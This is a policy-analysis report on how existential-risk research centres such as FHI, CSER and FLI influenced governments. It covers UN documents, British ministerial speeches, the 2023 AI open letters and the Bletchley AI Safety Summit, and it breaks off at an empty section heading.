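# Attention and policy change: what existential-risk research centres achieved in government

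## The centres, and the steps between an idea and a policy

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), extreme climate change, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2005 a few research centres have studied such risks as a distinct subject and have tried to make governments take them seriously. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. "The centres" means these three and the policy groups that grew out of them or worked closely with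 them.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace existential-risk research to transhumanists, people who hope that technology will radically improve human beings. Around the turn of the century, these transhumanists feared that uncontrolled AI would end that hope and destroy humanity. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, later supplied much of the field's funding and many of its researchers. Beard and Hobson think this history helps explain why the field still pays so much attention to AI and biotechnology.

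### Three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford University in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted nineteen years. At first it had a director and three salaried researchers, funded mostly by the benefactor James Martin, who gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its longest-serving members. Much larger grants followed Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. FHI put research first and looked for policy uses where it could. It usually picked a neglected topic, showed that progress on it was possible, and handed it on. Its contact with government came largely by invitation. Sandberg lists eight people from the institute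 whom the UK Parliament asked to present, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, so a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its website and archive remain in 2026, along with the organisations that its former staff went on to build.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with an announcement in November 2012, when it had no premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, it was running on a seed donation from Tallinn and time borrowed from an FHI manager. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and CSER's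 *About us* page gives a later full-time team of fourteen. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts, that would fund the work through to 2024. In *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), Tallinn recalled that the founders had three different visions for the centre: close links with the UK government, a higher public profile for the topic, and deep academic research. CSER tried to do all three, and the same account acknowledges that influencing policy takes time away from writing and teaching. CSER is still open in 2026, with S. M. Amadae as director, and is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

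The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is more a grant-maker and campaigner than a research group. Elon Musk provided early money for its AI safety grants, and in 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a gift that works partly as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances* page, it takes no money from governments or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* lists 22 staff besides the board and puts that year's spending at $17.4 million, of which $5.3 million went on policy research, outreach and advocacy. Spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, which FLI's *Financial Statements* break down into $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications, and $5.0 million for payroll, with most of the rest going on professional fees, contracts and travel. Nearly all the revenue came from the Lightcone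 Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director.

Of the three, FLI approaches governments most directly. It argues for particular laws, and its campaigning has become more openly political. In December 2026 its home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future". A month earlier, *The pro-human movement is winning*, by its head of US policy (Kleinman, 2026), commented on the Senate election results, which university research centres tend not to do.

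These three organisations share people and funding. Tallinn co-founded CSER and has sat on FLI's board from the start. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round of grants in 2015. FLI also paid for a five-year director's post at CSER from July 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* grant page. So if a minister cites FHI one year and CSER the next, the two citations are probably weaker evidence of independent influence than they appear.

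### The groups around them

Some of the work closest to government happened in smaller bodies. The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, analysed how governments should set priorities among unusual risks. It held a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry that led to a 2017 report on the diplomacy of existential risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started in 2017 as an FHI programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe and became the institute's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI announced plans for a larger presence in Washington in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a set of proposals on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, in 2021. It wrote the proposals with people from FHI and CSER,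 among others.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations has less power than its name suggests. An APPG is an informal group of members of the House of Commons and House of Lords who share an interest. There are hundreds, on subjects from housing to individual countries. None has official status within Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Future Homes, Skills and Innovation APPG* page. An APPG cannot summon witnesses or amend bills, and ministers do not have to reply to its reports. Parliament does not staff APPGs, so an outside organisation usually provides the secretariat. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) reports that the secretariat for this group was based at CSER when it launched in January 2018 under the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner.

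*APPG for Future Generations*, a retrospective by Sam, one of the people who ran the group, shows that it depended on a paid organiser even after recruiting 100 members. The secretariat started with about £30,000. Two part-time staff, joined in April 2020 by a junior full-timer, increased membership from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. By 2024 a single person was doing the job. When a family emergency took her abroad, nobody replaced her, and the group lost its registration that March. It re-registered in 2025 and was holding events again by November.

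### Why attention and policy come apart

Decades before FHI existed, Roger Cobb and Charles Elder's *Participation in American Politics* (1972) distinguished a public agenda from a formal one, which they called "systemic" and "institutional". An issue is on the public agenda when people are widely aware of it, many of them think someone should act, and they think the government should be the one to do it. The formal agenda is the much shorter list of items that decision-makers are actively considering. Issues can stay on the public agenda for years without reaching the formal one. Cobb and Elder also described a "pseudo-agenda", on which legislators register a demand to placate the people making it, without seriously intending to consider it. The standard example is a bill that its own sponsor expects to fail. Anyone who counts official references to human extinction has to consider how many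 were made only to placate someone.

FLI's marketing budget makes most sense as an attempt to influence the public agenda, while FHI and CSER mostly tried to reach the formal agenda directly, by briefing officials about dangers that few voters had thought about.

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three streams flow through government more or less independently. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis. The second is policies, which are detailed proposals that specialists circulate and refine, often for years before anybody wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel, pressure groups and the national mood. Big changes tend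 to happen when the three join, during what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows are short, so they benefit people who have a proposal ready and the persistence to attach it to a current problem.

Extinction fits poorly into the problem stream because it has no annual statistics and no government can learn from having experienced it. Smaller disasters have to serve as substitutes. Sandberg writes that the pandemic made global risks far more salient to decision-makers. *Future Proof* appeared in the pandemic's second year, which is roughly what one would expect from Kingdon's account.

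Kingdon's interviews also showed that the people who set agendas were mostly visible ones: the president and senior appointees, members of Congress, the parties and the press. Academics and researchers had more influence on which options the government considered once it had decided to look at a problem. If the centres mainly raised attention and did little to shape policy, they did roughly the reverse of what Kingdon found researchers doing. That is possible, because the fields he studied, health and transport in the 1970s, were crowded and this one was nearly empty. It's also possible that a pandemic or a jump in AI capabilities drew most of the attention, while the centres supplied the vocabulary.

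Supplying vocabulary can still be real influence, and Carol Weiss gave the best-known account of how. In articles from the late 1970s, notably "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization" (1979), Weiss argued that officials rarely take a study and apply its findings to a decision. Instead, concepts and generalisations from research reach them gradually, through colleagues, journalists and conferences, until they see a problem differently and often can't say where the idea came from. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" model and warned that bad research spreads this way as easily as good. FHI's own account of its ideas, which drew sneers and later became respectable, fits this model.

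Such influence leaves few traces. On Weiss's account, an official who has completely absorbed an idea won't cite anybody, so a lack of citations proves little. An organisation with no influence would also go uncited. The enlightenment model is therefore a good reason to look beyond citations, but it gives little support to any particular claim of success.

### A ladder of six steps

The table breaks the gap between attention and policy into six steps to make it easier to examine. Each step has its own kind of evidence.

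| Step | Meaning | Evidence that a proposal got there |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A centre, its work or one of its concepts appears in an official document or speech | The passage itself |
| Place on the agenda | Officials or legislators give the issue time, whatever they then decide | An inquiry's terms of reference, a scheduled debate, minutes, staff with the issue in their job description |
| Recommendation | A body with an official role in advising or scrutinising the government asks it to act | The paragraph in that body's published report |
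| Commitment | The government promises to act | A formal reply, strategy or ministerial statement that names the action |
| Change in force | A new or altered law, rule, budget, institution or official procedure is operating | A commencement date, a budget line, an office with people in it, a revised manual |
| Effect on risk | The catastrophe becomes less likely or would do less damage | Tests, exercises, measured capacity, and usually some modelling |

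Suppose a researcher at one of the centres publishes a paper arguing that Britain should store six months' supply of grain against a volcanic winter, when an eruption dims the sun enough to ruin harvests around the world. However many newspapers cover the paper, the proposal has not yet reached the first step towards becoming policy.

A minister then quotes the paper in a speech on food security. That is a mention, and it may reflect only a speechwriter's brief research. The proposal is on the agenda once a select committee opens an inquiry into how a large eruption would affect food supply, or a department assigns two officials to cost the reserve. An APPG meeting on the subject is weaker evidence, since it shows only that some parliamentarians are interested.

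After taking evidence, the committee publishes a report recommending the reserve. People can easily mistake this for government policy, particularly when they read in a headline that "Parliament" wants something. Select committees consist of backbench MPs or peers who scrutinise ministers, and ministers do not sit on them. They can send for witnesses and papers, which an APPG can't, and the same report from an APPG would count as lobbying. By convention the government replies to a select committee in writing within about two months, but it can reject the whole report. Committees of the US Congress have more power because they can rewrite a bill, though the bill must still pass both chambers and the president can veto it.

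Suppose the government's reply accepts the idea and promises a reserve by 2030. That is a commitment, and many accounts of success stop around here. Sam, after checking what had become of the APPG's own successes, warns against this: "A government commitment does not a policy change make." The minister may move on, or the Treasury may refuse the money. A change is in force only when the budget contains a line for grain and a public body is buying it under binding rules.

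Even then, the danger may be just as great. The grain could be feed barley, or be stored in a port that the same disaster would close. Evidence that the risk had fallen would be tonnes of edible grain in usable places, an exercise showing that lorries could distribute it, and a credible estimate of how many fewer people would go hungry. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe falling, so for most existential risks, demonstrating this last step depends on argument and models even when everything has gone well.

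Proposals don't always go through the steps in order. A civil servant might read the paper and quietly add volcanic winter to a planning manual, which would be a change in force with no earlier mention, inquiry or promise. Secondments like those FHI arranged could easily work this way, and an outsider would struggle to find out. The steps also don't measure importance. A one-line amendment to that manual is a later step than a committee's year-long inquiry into the national food supply, but it might matter much less.

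## Mentions in official documents

Mentions in official documents are the lowest level of policy influence and the easiest to count. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, its online collection of resolutions, reports and meeting records. They found 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for all other risks, from AI and synthetic biology to supervolcanic eruptions, and for existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to these other dangers, and urged member states to press for work on them like the existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

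Nuclear war's share of the mentions is unsurprising. In 1978, 27 years before FHI opened, the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament declared that the arms race confronted mankind with a "threat of self-extinction". Diplomats spoke this way before the Oxford and Cambridge centres existed, so the centres can claim little credit for mentions of nuclear war.

The count is also a poor guide to how much work the UN does on particular dangers. The World Health Organization can spend years preparing for pandemics without calling any of them existential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute whose book *The Precipice* (2020) argues that humanity has entered an unusually dangerous period, made a similar observation when the institute announced his first piece for a UN report. He said the UN already engaged a lot with individual risks, such as nuclear and biological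 ones, but less with existential risk as a whole. Boyd and Wilson's figures mostly measure how rarely UN documents group these dangers into one class. The figures are a useful baseline because the centres' main message was that the dangers belong together.

Whether nuclear war still accounts for two thirds of such mentions is unknown. Finding out would require running the same search terms on the same library, because a small change of wording, such as adding "existential threat" to "existential risk", could change the total a lot. Boyd and Wilson found little discussion of existential risk as a general category, but several prominent UN texts since 2020 have discussed it. That is a real change in what senior officials sign, but these texts are too few to show how the proportions have changed across the whole library. Similar counts could be made in the UK's Hansard and the US Congressional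 Record, though they would be noisier because politicians use "existential" so freely.

### Five kinds of mention

Totals also treat very different passages as equal. The table sorts mentions by what the official text does with a centre's work.

| Kind | What the official text does | What this is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | Cites the work as a reference | Somebody involved in the drafting knew of it |
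| Quotation | Repeats a researcher's words | The speaker found the words useful, perhaps for another cause |
| Use of a concept | Uses an idea in the centres' sense, with or without credit | The idea has entered some officials' vocabulary |
| Acceptance of an argument | Endorses a conclusion, such as that human-made risks now exceed natural ones | Whoever approved the text was willing to agree in public |
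| Heading with a task attached | Gives the risk its own section and asks somebody to do something about it | An official may have to spend time on it |

Some mentions in official documents come close to putting an issue on the agenda, while a footnote may reflect only brief reading. *Global existential risks* (2023), from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, cites *The Precipice* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an endnote on how existential threats differ from merely catastrophic ones. The main text is neutral and ends with the question of how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats that differ greatly in likelihood and timing.

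An official text can also name the centres without approving of them. The Government of Canada (2023) listed the prominence of FHI and CSER among the reasons why existential risks would be on the agenda at the UN's 2024 summit, alongside endorsements from technology billionaires and the support of effective altruists. In the same passage, it reported growing scepticism about the idea's philosophical foundations and the motives of some of its best-known supporters. A keyword search would count the passage as a success for both centres, even though it would probably make readers more wary of them.

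### Two British speeches

Sandberg's history of FHI lists three mentions as signs of the institute's influence, and two of them come from speeches by British ministers in 2021. He writes that the UK prime minister quoted Ord's book at the UN General Assembly. *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021) quotes "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", but it does not name the book or FHI, or use the term "existential risk".

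Ord's influence on the speech probably went further than that line. Boris Johnson began by observing that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. On the scale of an eighty-year human life, humanity is sixteen. Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent in *The Precipice*. Johnson continued the comparison to the end of the speech, where he hoped that the COP26 climate summit would be humanity's sixteenth birthday.

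But he used it to argue for cutting carbon emissions. Johnson asked other countries for commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees", and mentioned AI only as a way to produce more food. Ord has written that the most likely climate scenarios could be devastating but would not be existential catastrophes, and that only some of the extreme ones might be. Johnson had borrowed a striking image from existential-risk research for a cause that already had a summit planned. In the table's terms this is a very visible quotation, but it gives no reason to think that the government had changed its mind about extinction.

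Sandberg's other British example is that the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, favourably mentioned *Future Proof*, which FHI co-wrote. He almost certainly means Mordaunt (2021), *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, in which Penny Mordaunt launched a call for evidence at RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The published text does not mention *Future Proof*. Mordaunt instead praised the institute, under a slightly wrong name. She wanted officials to keep up with research by bodies such as "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" into how people would fare against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters of a new scale.

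Mordaunt may have departed from the script, but it seems more likely that Sandberg turned praise for the institute into praise for its report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published *Future Proof*, responded to the speech that same week. It called Mordaunt's words encouraging and then introduced *Future Proof* separately, as setting out the steps the government still had to take.

Even without the report, this is a better mention than Johnson's. Mordaunt used "existential risk" in something like the centres' sense and accepted part of their argument, that officials understood the largest risks poorly and should learn from people who studied them. In that sentence, though, she committed the government only to reading. She also used the speech to announce a national Situation Centre, a resilience forum and emergency alerts to mobile phones, but presented none of these as a response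 to extinction risks.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* later quoted the sentence in full as one sign that the call for evidence had set "a promising direction". The main practical value of a supportive line in a ministerial speech may be that campaigners can quote it back to the department when they ask for something more expensive.

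### An essay inside a UN report

Sandberg's remaining example is Ord's signed essay in the UN Development Programme's Human Development Report, *The next frontier* (2020). "Existential risks to humanity" sets out much of the argument of *The Precipice*.

Ord starts with natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if the chance of extinction in each century were high. He infers that the total natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 300 per century and more likely 1 in 2,000 or lower. This reasoning cannot set an upper limit on human-made risks because the record is too short. Surviving the 75 years since the first nuclear weapons is weak evidence about the next hundred. Ord thinks human-made risks are probably now the greater threat.

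The essay then explains why governments neglect the problem. Protection from extinction benefits all countries and all later generations, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Many of the risks can't be solved by one country alone, and international agreements develop more slowly than technology. The task feels too large for most national leaders, yet they have never formally given it to an international body. The idea of protecting humanity from extinction is also recent. Ord notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. The next Human Development Report carried a sequel, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022).

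This is far more material than a quotation in a speech, but the UN did not adopt any of it. According to the report's opening pages, its findings are not the official position of UNDP or of the states on its board, and Ord signed the essay under his FHI title. Like an opinion article in a newspaper, the essay was included because the editors thought their readers should see it. It would be wrong to count it as the UN accepting an argument, because the words are FHI's own.

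The foreword is more interesting evidence because UNDP's head, Achim Steiner, wrote it. He describes an age "in which the dominant risk to our survival is ourselves". Ord writes in his essay that "the dominant risks to its survival come from humanity itself". One may have influenced the other, or both may have drawn the idea from the report's theme, the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch defined by human activity. Steiner then discusses carbon, extreme weather and inequality, but not AI or engineered pandemics. If he borrowed from Ord, this is the kind of uncredited absorption that Carol Weiss described, and a search for FHI's name would not have found it.

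### *Our Common Agenda*

FHI's contact with the UN went back at least to October 2015, when Bostrom spoke there about AI and international security. The most consequential contact came around 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres's office took advice from Ord after member states had asked Guterres for recommendations on future challenges. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord said, among other things, that "future generations" should not simply mean young people and that international institutions should start to address risks even more severe than COVID-19, including existential ones.

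In the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres discussed younger and future generations in separate sections of the chapter on succeeding generations. He warned that COVID-19 might "pale in comparison" with later challenges. In a section on major risks, he wrote that some "are even existential". He listed nuclear weapons, technological advances, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to humans. He also wanted preparations that would work for any type of crisis. Ord had made a similar argument in a 2020 essay, where he opposed leaving each risk to its own community of specialists.

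Ord's advice and the text agree well enough that he probably had some influence, particularly on the vocabulary, but no published evidence shows what the drafters would have written without him. Guterres's office received about 500 submissions for the report, and many people must have thought during the pandemic that something worse was possible. The section on major risks also doesn't mention AI, the danger most closely associated with FHI. Guterres dealt with AI under digital cooperation, where he suggested regulation to keep it in line with shared global values.

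*Our Common Agenda* clearly goes beyond quotation, since it gives major risks their own heading and attaches tasks. These vary in how definite they are:

- Guterres wanted a better definition of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but assigned the job to nobody and set no date.
- He proposed that the UN give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years.
- He proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of arrangements that would start automatically in a sufficiently large crisis. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and experts, and then stand down. He stressed that it would not be a permanent body.

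Guterres also proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, a special envoy for future generations, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ whose original work ended in 1994 when the last trust territory became independent. A secretary-general can publish reports on his own authority, but most of the other proposals needed the consent of states. He suggested that states take them up at a Summit of the Future in 2023.

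### What states agreed in the *Pact for the Future*

The summit took place a year late, in September 2024. Governments adopted the *Pact for the Future* there without a vote, and its opening paragraphs warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. This is in one respect the strongest mention so far, because national delegations negotiated the Pact over many months and could have struck the phrase out, whereas Ord's essay was his own and *Our Common Agenda* was the Secretary-General's.

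The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) report that came out of the workshop with Finland's foreign ministry recommended building international attention and support for reducing existential risk, as a policy in its own right. The Pact partly meets that recommendation. It mentions existential risk in its description of the world, but none of its 56 numbered actions is about existential risk.

Some governments disliked the idea of giving the Secretary-General new powers in a crisis, and the final text drops both the Emergency Platform's name and its automatic trigger. In it, governments ask the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. Under the text, an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock. That is odd given that nuclear war accounted for most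 of the UN's mentions of existential risk in Boyd and Wilson's count.

The proposals on future generations gained more formal recognition. Governments attached a Declaration on Future Generations to the Pact and defined future generations as those that do not yet exist. Ord had made the same distinction, as philosophers and lawyers had long before him. The declaration is not legally binding, governments only noted the proposal for a special envoy in it, and the Trusteeship Council remained dormant.

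In July 2025 the UN published a Global Risk Report, a task set out in *Our Common Agenda*. The report is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, business, universities and civil society. It collects their opinions about which global risks matter most and how ready international institutions are for them, but does not estimate the chance of extinction.

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the most substantial new institutions, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it. Both fulfilled promises in the Global Digital Compact, another annex to the Pact. They came mainly from the UN's work on digital technology and the recommendations of a separate advisory body on AI, so the sentences about existential risk deserve little of the credit. Heads of state are due to review the Pact in 2028, four years after its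 adoption. Unless something changes, the language on existential risk will still have no body or budget of its own.

### Why totals mislead

The most obvious difficulty in counting mentions is that "existential" has several meanings. A few sentences before Mordaunt described international work on existential risk as "relatively new", she called climate change "a truly existential risk for all of us". Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, so she can't have meant quite the same thing both times. When leaders of low-lying island states speak of an existential threat, they often mean that their country could disappear, rather than that humanity could go extinct. An MP might call a tax rise an existential threat to village pubs. Researchers have to either read every passage or search only for narrow phrases and miss officials who express the idea in their own words.

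Another difficulty is that the centres helped to write some of the documents. Sandberg's list of FHI's policy work includes a chapter on existential risk from new technologies, which Ord and his colleague Nick Beckstead wrote for the 2014 annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential, produced with CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva. UNDRR and the Council then commissioned a further review, also prepared with CSER and the Simon Institute. The review lists two CSER researchers, Charlotte Hammer and S. M. Amadae.

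References to CSER in such documents are weak evidence that the UN has noticed CSER's work, because CSER helped to produce the documents. The collaboration is better evidence, because a UN office with many possible partners chose CSER for something close to the work of definition that Guterres had left unassigned. An accurate tally would record the collaboration separately, as participation. It would also check for repeated quotations. If a parliamentary committee printed CSER's paper on the resilience strategy as written evidence, for example, a search would find Mordaunt's sentence about FHI a second time.

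Officials now have much more to cite. Jehn and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk in OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work. About 150 more appear each year. Civil servants who search for work on supervolcanoes or engineered viruses are therefore more likely to find this literature than in 2005, even if their department is no more concerned about extinction than it was then. Dividing official mentions by the number of publications would probably overcorrect for this, because FHI and CSER set out to create the field and are responsible for some of its growth. Jehn and colleagues also found that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain and that a small group of authors writes much of it. Government advisers who want references on existential risk will often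 cite the centres simply because they wrote so much of what exists.

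## The 2023 open letters and the UK AI Safety Summit

The British government's March 2023 white paper on AI barely discussed existential risk, which it classed as high-impact and low-probability. By November the government was hosting an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Campaigners had published two open letters that spring. FLI, which organised the first, wanted a pause in training and did not get it. So 2023 is a useful test of whether a centre can get a risk onto the agenda without getting the policy it asked for.

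### A six-month pause and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the main developers. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange this quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market.

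FLI also had a longer list of what it wanted from governments: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, ways to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. These were broad topics more than specific proposals. FLI's policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, came out three weeks after the letter.

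Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also named the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The signature count on the institute's site later reached 31,810. No government imposed a moratorium, and the leading companies did not agree to a joint pause. Musk announced his own new AI company, xAI, that July.

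The other letter was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that is not one of the centres this report covers, organised the letter and published it on 30 May. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

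Altman and Hassabis could sign this statement without committing to slow AI development, because it proposed no policy. That probably explains much of the difference between the two lists of signatories. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is close to FHI and CSER's long-standing argument that these dangers belong in one class. Their thinking had clearly spread, but the Center for AI Safety deserves the credit for collecting the signatures.

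### From a taskforce to an institute

The table gives the main British events of 2023 and the role of the centres in published accounts of each.

| Date | Event | Role of the centres |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce | None named |
| 22 March | FLI's pause letter | FLI wrote and published it |
| 24 April | Ministers give the taskforce £100 million | None named |
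| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None named |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety organised it |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | None named |
| 18 June | The investor Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair | None named |
| 7 September | Hogarth renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce and lists its partners | FHI, CSER and FLI are not on the list |
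| 26–30 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute; the government reports on companies' safety practices | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience contributed to the report; a former member of GovAI joined the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | FLI, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience attended |

The taskforce predates both letters. Ministers announced it in an update to Britain's foreign and security policy, nine days before the date on FLI's letter and a day before GPT-4 came out. Its background was commercial. Tech Monitor reported that BT's head of data and AI had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and needed national investment in large language models.

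In April ministers still described the taskforce mainly as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* said the money would go on infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots expected within six months. It presented safety mostly as a condition for public trust, and therefore for wide use. By June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the summit as a "key focus" for the coming months. At most, then, the letters help to explain why ministers changed the taskforce's purpose, but not why Britain had a taskforce with £100 million.

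The change affected government hiring. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that when he arrived in June the department employed one frontier AI specialist, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had a combined fifty years, and by 30 October it had 150, according to Hogarth (2023). Combined years of experience are an odd measure of a research team, but this is one of the few before-and-after figures from 2023 that measures government action rather than discussion.

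Some of the new staff had links to the centres. The second progress report, also titled *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), announced that Jade Leung was joining from OpenAI and recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis. Leung had helped run GovAI when it was still part of FHI, and by 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer. David Krueger came from Cambridge to help set up the taskforce, though the government's report lists him under a machine-learning laboratory rather than CSER.

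The policy groups did most of the other work that outsiders can trace. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI wrote several memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the technology department and spoke at the summit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped to write and review parts of a 50-page government report on nine safety practices for AI companies, particularly those on sharing information about models and on managing risk. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, attended the summit's opening day and took a post advising the department one day a week. Time noted that she had previously worked at CSER. These accounts come mostly from the groups themselves, but they are specific enough for officials to contradict, and the secondments would be especially hard to invent.

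FLI's letter was far better known, but FLI appears in the official record of the summit only on the guest list. That list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names neither FHI nor CSER. It includes the University of Oxford, which could cover someone from FHI, although the institute had by then been under a hiring freeze for three years and would close five months later.

### What came out of Bletchley

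On the summit's first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that Sunak had pressed other governments to accept language of that kind. The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its warning, and nothing in it would stop a training run. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and the openness need only be "context-appropriate".

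The next day a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as recognising the importance of governments and developers working together on it. China, which had agreed to the declaration, is not on that list. Companies had already promised Britain early access to their models, but no law required them to provide it. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress "limited, but meaningful" and said there were few details about the access.

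Governments also asked Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, said the report would not recommend policies or regulation. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the clearest policy change of the year. It was at first only a commitment, but it soon had a budget, premises and staff, and in 2024 AISI's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 researchers. FLI's letter had asked for public money for technical safety research, among other things, and the British government did something close to that. FLI still can't claim credit for the original £100 million, which ministers had promised for a taskforce with a different purpose. It could claim some credit for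 redirecting the money if the letter helped to change ministers' minds.

### What changed ministers' minds

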